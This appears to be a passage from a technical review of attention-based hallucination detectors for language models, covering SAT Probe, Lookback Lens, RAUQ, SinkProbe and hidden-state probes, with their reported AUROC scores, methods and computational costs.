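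I think this is good evidence that recognising an entity increases attention to it, which would explain why attention predicts popularity.

The steering result does not show that the extra attention produces true answers. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention here, not accuracy, and steering changes the content that heads copy from the name as well as the weight they give it. In a separate test on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, steering with the "known" direction could even cause an error. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" direction was added.

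### Familiar names and wrong facts

A model can also recognise a real person and still retrieve the wrong fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that appears with his name in many texts. They argue that such an error comes from the same internal process as a correct answer, so a detector based on that process will miss it.

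Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in WikiData. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about the person. They called the other errors "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

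They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time. These are the AUROC scores for Llama:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights on the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal vector at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Internal vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Confidence | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

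The attention detector, which follows SAT Probe, identifies unassociated errors very well but does barely better than guessing on associated ones. Its results on Mistral were similar, at 0.87 for unassociated errors and 0.58 for associated ones. Confidence did no better than guessing on Llama's associated errors, so using it instead would not solve the problem.

A detector's overall score can be high despite this weakness. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors. If the AUROC from attention stayed at 0.58 for these errors and 0.92 for the rest, the overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.58 + 0.84 × 0.92, or about 0.87. The weakness matters more for famous people. In the group with the most page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. In the group with the fewest views, they made up about 1%.

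Part of the result follows from the study's design. Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors because blocking attention to the name changed the output a lot, so weak attention was unlikely to identify these errors. They acknowledge this, and point out that disturbing the vectors at the name and at the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. A model could also depend on a name without knowing anything about the person. Asked for the father of someone with a Japanese name, it might guess a common Japanese name, and blocking attention to the name would change that guess. Associated errors are concentrated among famous people, which suggests that such guesses don't explain all of them, but they could explain some of the 1,406.

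Even with these reservations, the study shows that many wrong answers depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. This fits with what Yuksekgonul and colleagues observed in Llama-2, which sometimes attended to a name and still answered incorrectly. Strong attention to a name is better evidence that the model recognises the person than that its answer is correct.

The model may still hold some information about whether its answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that separated correct from incorrect answers in a chat version of Gemma, leaving out questions it refused. The best direction, read just before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active in ordinary text, on phrases about undisclosed or undecided matters. *HACK* (2025) studies another kind of error, in which the model gives a wrong answer that conflicts with its internal knowledge,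 so recognising the name is not enough there either.

### Changing attention to see what happens

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to change the attention and check the answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested that future work could change attention as a possible way to fix errors. Later experiments have changed attention both during training and while the model answers.

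In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed a model's attention to names through training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of them. In some runs, they replaced all the questions of one kind, such as what someone studied, with questions about people who weren't in the biographies. They tested every version on the other half of the 2,000. On the affected kind of question, accuracy was less than half that of a model fine-tuned only on people from the biographies, and attention to the names was lower too.

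The test people were equally familiar to the model before each round of fine-tuning, so differences in how often it had read about them can't explain why attention and accuracy fell together. But fine-tuning changes the whole model and could have damaged the two separately.

Dang and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged fine-tuning from changing the output of the attention layers. This substantially reduced errors on the affected questions and on a separate set of real-world questions. On the real-world set, however, accuracy improved while attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty, so the two can move in opposite directions. The researchers explain that training on familiar facts normally increases attention to names, and the penalty suppresses this increase. A simpler remedy raised both accuracy and attention to names. When familiar examples made up 20%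 of the training data and came at the end, accuracy on the invented people nearly matched that of a model trained only on familiar examples.

Other methods raise a model's attention to chosen words as it runs, without retraining it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, introduced SEKA, which changes the keys of the chosen tokens so that selected heads attend to them more. In one test, on CounterFact, the prompt states an old fact and then a new one that replaces it, and SEKA highlights the new one. Qwen3-4B's score for preferring the new fact rose from 45.0 to 99.0 with SEKA, but only to 57.7 with asterisks around the new fact. It reached 97.2 with PASTA, an earlier method that reduces selected heads' attention to everything except the highlighted text.

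These are large gains, but the answer is in the prompt, so the test measures whether the model follows the text, not whether it can recall a fact from training. CounterFact's new facts are also invented, so a high score means the model repeats a false statement when told to. SEKA's success with long prompts doesn't measure recall either, because highlighting the middle passages helped Qwen3 models find an answer located there.

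Raising attention doesn't reliably help even when the answer or instruction is in the prompt. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods can make models follow instructions better, but *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that PASTA at its recommended strength lowered performance on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. The choice of heads also matters. When Li and colleagues made random changes to the keys and stopped selecting heads, Qwen3-4B's score on a pronoun-rewriting task fell from 90.5 to 37.0.

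*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an experiment on older models that comes closer to testing recall. Each prompt included a statement that contradicted a fact from training. The experiment multiplied the last token's attention to the attribute in the prompt, in two heads of GPT-2 and three of Pythia. The share of cases in which the model favored the true fact rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 and from 30% to 50% in Pythia. So changing a few attention weights can lead a model to favor a fact it already holds. But the experiment increased attention to the attribute, not to the name, and these results are for the multiplier that gave the highest rate of factual recall. SAT Probe concerns questions that the model must answer from memory alone, and none of these experiments raised attention to a name in such a question.

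## What have later hallucination detectors done with attention?

Later detectors also predict errors from attention weights, but they use different weights from SAT Probe, and some need no labelled answers or marked names. Most of their papers do not cite SAT Probe, though *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) discusses it as earlier work. None of these papers used it as a baseline, so their results can't show whether the newer methods would beat it on the questions it was built for. The closest thing to a rerun of SAT Probe is still the detector that Cheang and colleagues trained on attention to people's names.

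### Watching a supplied text instead of a name

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied models that had the right facts in front of them, in an article to summarise or a passage to answer from, and still got them wrong. Their detector compares a model's attention to that text with its attention to the words it has already written. Suppose the supplied text has $N$ tokens and the model is about to write token $t$ of its output. For one head, with attention weights $\alpha$, they compute

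$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j, \qquad \text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

Both quantities are averages per token, so a head can have a low ratio even when most of its attention is on the article. If a head places 0.6 of its attention on a 300-token article and 0.4 on 20 tokens of output, the averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and the ratio is about 0.09.

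The rest of the method resembles SAT Probe's. Each attention head in the chat version of Llama-2 7B gives one number, and a logistic regression predicts from these numbers whether the text supports a passage of the output. GPT-4o produced the training labels by marking the unsupported parts of 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions.

Chuang and colleagues compared the ratios with classifiers trained on hidden states, which is the usual name for a model's internal vectors. These are the AUROC scores when each detector moved to a task it had not trained on, using the best of three layers for the hidden states:

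| Trained on → tested on | Stretch of text judged | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | spans marked in advance | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries → questions | spans marked in advance | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Questions → summaries | every 8-token window | 0.661 | 0.583 |
| Summaries → questions | every 8-token window | 0.660 | 0.594 |

When the spans are marked in advance, lookback ratios and hidden states each do better in one comparison. Windows are a more realistic test, because nobody has marked the errors while a model is writing. On windows, the ratios have a clear lead, although neither method does well. Within a single task, hidden states lead instead, scoring about 0.97 on windows compared with about 0.86 for lookback ratios.

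The detector can also guide the model as it writes. The model drafts eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one the detector rates least likely to contain unsupported content, and repeats. On 1,000 articles from a news collection that the detector had not trained on, this cut the number of summaries with unsupported content from 510 to 414. The same procedure with hidden-state classifiers left at least 511 such summaries, so the gain did not come merely from drafting more candidates.

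This is a different kind of error from the one SAT Probe predicts. GPT-4o was told to treat anything missing from the document as false, so a true fact that the model added from memory counted as an error, while a falsehood copied from the document did not. SAT Probe's questions supply no text to look back at. The lookback ratio is also undefined when SAT Probe reads the model's attention, because the model has written nothing yet and $t - 1$ is zero.

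More attention to the source went with supported text in some heads and with unsupported text in others. The detector did better with both groups, scoring 0.828 on summaries with the 100 heads that had the largest coefficients of either sign, compared with about 0.75 with 100 heads from only one group. Chuang and colleagues guess that the heads linked to unsupported text keep the output consistent with itself.

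### Doing without labels and marked tokens

Vazhentsev and colleagues developed RAUQ, a detector that needs no training. It measures how strongly each token of the answer attends to the token just before it. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply.

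They then compared correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, looking back as far as six tokens. Average attention differed substantially only for the two nearest tokens, and more for the nearest. RAUQ uses that one alone:

1. In each layer of the middle third of the model, choose the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token.
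2. Give each answer token $i$ a confidence $c_i = \alpha\,p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$, where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the chosen head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first token's confidence is just its probability.
3. Average $-\log c_i$ over the answer, and report the highest average among the layers.

Because $c_{i-1}$ is part of the formula for $c_i$, uncertainty about one token carries over to the next. With $\alpha = 1$, the attention term vanishes and the method reduces to perplexity. Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for all base models, after trying values on a small sample with Llama 3.1 8B.

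Over four models and three tasks (question answering, summarisation and translation), RAUQ's mean AUROC was 0.716, slightly higher than perplexity's 0.710. On question answering, it beat the plain probability of the answer by between 0.005 and 0.013. Attention adds some useful information to confidence here, as it did in SAT Probe's Combined version, but the probabilities already provide most of the signal.

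The finding about nearby tokens doesn't contradict SAT Probe, which relies on attention to a name further back, because a six-token window will usually miss the name in the question. SAT Probe also reads attention earlier, at the last token of the prompt, while RAUQ's attention term starts at the second token of the answer. A model could attend weakly to an unfamiliar name and then, while writing a wrong answer, attend weakly to the word it has just written.

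RAUQ does challenge the dependence on labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared it with seven trained detectors, using a score that measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system withholds the most doubtful ones. Random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. RAUQ averaged 0.432. Lookback Lens averaged 0.495 when trained on the dataset it was tested on, but only 0.166 when trained on all the others. The best trained detector in that harder test scored 0.279.

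Chuang and colleagues may have avoided that collapse because they transferred their detector between two tasks that both supplied a text. Vazhentsev and colleagues mixed in trivia, mathematics and translation, and a ratio learned on translations may mean little for a trivia question. They also describe SAT Probe as generalising poorly, a reasonable guess that they did not test.

RAUQ also misses some errors that repeat common misbeliefs. Half of the 20 TruthfulQA answers it rated least uncertain were wrong, and most of those errors were of this kind. They resemble the "associated" errors described by Cheang and colleagues, in which a model repeats something its training data often links to the subject.

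### Using the whole attention map

SinkProbe avoids marking tokens in a different way, by scoring all of them. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) introduced this detector in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* and built it around attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a great deal of attention but carry little meaning. The strongest sink is typically the special token that marks the beginning of the text. One explanation for sinks is that heads put attention on them to avoid mixing too much information into each vector.

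SinkProbe takes a prompt together with the finished answer, $T$ tokens in all, numbered from 0. It then works as follows:

1. In each head, compute a sink score for every token $i$, which is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1} A_{u,i}$$

2. Sort the scores within each head and keep the $k$ largest, discarding the information about which tokens they belong to.
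3. Join these numbers for all heads and layers into one list, and train a logistic regression on it to predict whether the answer is wrong.

With $k = 10$, Llama 3.2 3B yields 6,720 features. When Binkowski and colleagues added the L1 penalty that SAT Probe uses, the regression kept only 1% to 4% of the features in the cases they examined. The top-ranked sink was nearly always in the prompt, but lower-ranked ones were often in the answer, especially on mathematical problems. Most sinks were special tokens, spaces or punctuation. SinkProbe therefore gets its signal largely from the least informative tokens, unlike SAT Probe, which uses attention to the most informative words in the question.

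SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 tests, which paired four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with seven datasets. On TriviaQA, where the model must answer from memory, as in SAT Probe's tests, it scored 0.835 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.878 for Mistral Nemo.

Most of SinkProbe's wins were by less than 2%, often less than the variation between test folds. The scores also use the best of nine values of $k$, and a detector such as Lookback Lens has no equivalent setting to tune, so some of the smaller wins could come from that choice. SinkProbe was compared only with other attention-based detectors, so the results don't show whether it beats the model's confidence, which was the strongest baseline against SAT Probe.

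The paper's more interesting claim is that several earlier attention detectors partly measure sinks without naming them. How well this holds varies with the detector:

- **Spectral features.** An earlier method of Binkowski's treats the attention map as a graph and uses the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the graph's points connect. Tokens attend only backwards, so this matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries. These equal $s_i - A_{i,i}$, the sink score minus the token's attention to itself. The link is exact.
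- **Self-attention.** LLM-Check averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. A token that attends heavily to a sink has less attention left for itself, which lowers the score.
- **Topological divergence.** MTopDiv treats strong attention as a short distance and finds the shortest set of links that joins the answer's tokens to the prompt. Sinks provide short links, so they tend to appear in the result.
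- **Lookback ratios.** These have no algebraic relation to sink scores, but a sink in the answer takes attention away from the supplied text and lowers the ratio.

The last of these arguments depends only on a head's weights summing to 1, so it should apply to SAT Probe as well. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token has at most 0.1 left for a player's name. Weak attention to the name may therefore partly reflect a strong sink. Binkowski and colleagues do not discuss SAT Probe, and their results do not settle the question.

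They also looked at whether the sinks have any effect. Sinks often contribute little to the attention output despite their large weights. In the middle layers, however, the features that mattered most to the probe came from the same layers where the size of the attention output differed most between wrong and right answers. This match did not hold in some other layers, and the authors say they have not shown that sinks cause hallucinations. Testing that would require changing the sinks and seeing whether the errors change.

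### Skipping the attention weights

Many recent detectors ignore attention weights and train on hidden states, which every forward pass produces. The reported scores are sometimes far above SAT Probe's. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and reached AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets.

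But these probes had an easier job, because the datasets supplied the answers, half of them true and half false, and the model only read them. A probe that recognises false statements in supplied text may not be able to predict the model's own mistakes. The score on one of the datasets, HaluEval, was 0.998. Chuang and colleagues had declined to use HaluEval because its true and false answers come from different sources, so a classifier might learn to tell the sources apart. Aiersilan also tried attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads over the tokens. It scored 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval, where each question comes with a supporting text, but no more than 0.774 on the other datasets.

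Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, come closer to SAT Probe's task, since they predict errors before the model writes anything. They call their detector an attention probe, but it never reads the model's attention weights. It takes the hidden state $h_j$ of each prompt token at one layer and combines them with weights of its own:

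$$\hat h = \sum_j w_j h_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}}$$

Here $q$ is a vector the probe learns in training, and a logistic regression turns $\hat h$ into a probability of error. A large $w_j$ means token $j$ was useful to the probe, not that the language model attended to it. The probe learns which tokens matter, so nobody has to mark the constraint tokens.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev also changed the labels. Instead of marking a single answer right or wrong, as SAT Probe's labels do, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that were wrong, which estimates the risk under random sampling. These are the AUROC scores on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

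| Model | Average of hidden states | Attention probe | Attention probe, ten-sample labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.586 | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.615 | 0.729 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.639 | 0.790 | 0.815 |

Learned weights help more than the new labels do. Waiting for the answer helps only in some cases. On SQuAD, another set of short-answer questions, the best probe that also saw the answer was ahead by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), but on Natural Questions with Qwen3.5 9B, predicting before the answer worked better. The middle layers were often the most informative, which would allow stopping early, as with SAT Probe. The Llama-2 scores are lower than most of SAT Probe's, but real search queries are more varied than a single template, so the scores are weak evidence about which method is better.

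### The cost of reading attention

Hidden states are also more practical to use, because fast software for running language models never stores the attention weights. There is one weight for every pair of tokens in every head. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) estimate in *FlashAttention with Statistics* that the weights for one 32-head layer take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens, and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000.

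FlashAttention, a widely used method, never holds the complete set of attention weights in memory. It works through the tokens in small blocks, discarding each block after use. For each token, it keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores and a running weighted sum of the content, then divides the sum by the total at the end. A detector that needs the weights normally has to switch to slower software that stores them. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that RAUQ adds only 0.3% to the running time, but they treat the weights as already available.

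Volodichev and colleagues found that detectors can mostly get what they need without the full matrix. FlashAttention keeps one number per token, the logarithm of its total, $\text{LSE}_i$. Any single weight can then be recovered from its raw score $s_{ij}$ as $A_{i,j} = e^{s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i}$. How much extra work this takes depends on the detector:

| Detector | What it needs | How to get it |
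|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | total attention on the supplied text | another running total in the same pass |
| RAUQ | attention to the preceding token | a few lookups per token afterwards |
| SinkProbe | total attention that each token receives | a second pass over all the scores |
| MTopDiv | the whole attention graph | storing the full matrix |

Collecting the statistics for five published detectors in every head and layer of Qwen3 8B made a forward pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. With the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the pass took about 170% longer at 2,000 tokens, mostly because of fixed overhead in the surrounding code. On one long example, the standard method added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes of memory, while the new method added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes.

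SAT Probe is not among the five, but running it this way would take little computation. For a two-token name in Llama-2 7B, it only has to look up two weights from each of 1,024 heads. The new code would need a small change, because it collects statistics only for the tokens of the response and SAT Probe uses the last token of the prompt. The full matrix is small enough to store for a one-sentence question about a basketball player, but the saving would matter for a question at the end of a long document or conversation.

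Volodichev and colleagues also tested whether attention helps when hidden states are already available. They had small Qwen3 models read a text, a question and another model's answer, and trained probes to judge whether the text supported the answer. Across three benchmarks and four model sizes, attention features significantly improved F1, a score that balances missed errors against false alarms, in six of twelve cases and never significantly lowered it. Some of those gains were only over probes that used output probabilities. The clearest gain over hidden states was on HaluBench with the 8B model, where adding sink scores raised F1 from 0.742 to 0.791. Sink scores alone beat hidden states alone in eight of the twelve cases.

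With a separate model as the reader, a detector can check answers from commercial systems that do not expose their attention. This works because the evidence is in the supplied text, which is available to any model. When a question is answered from memory, the reader has much less evidence to use, because its familiarity with a basketball player, for example, may be quite different from that of the model that answered.
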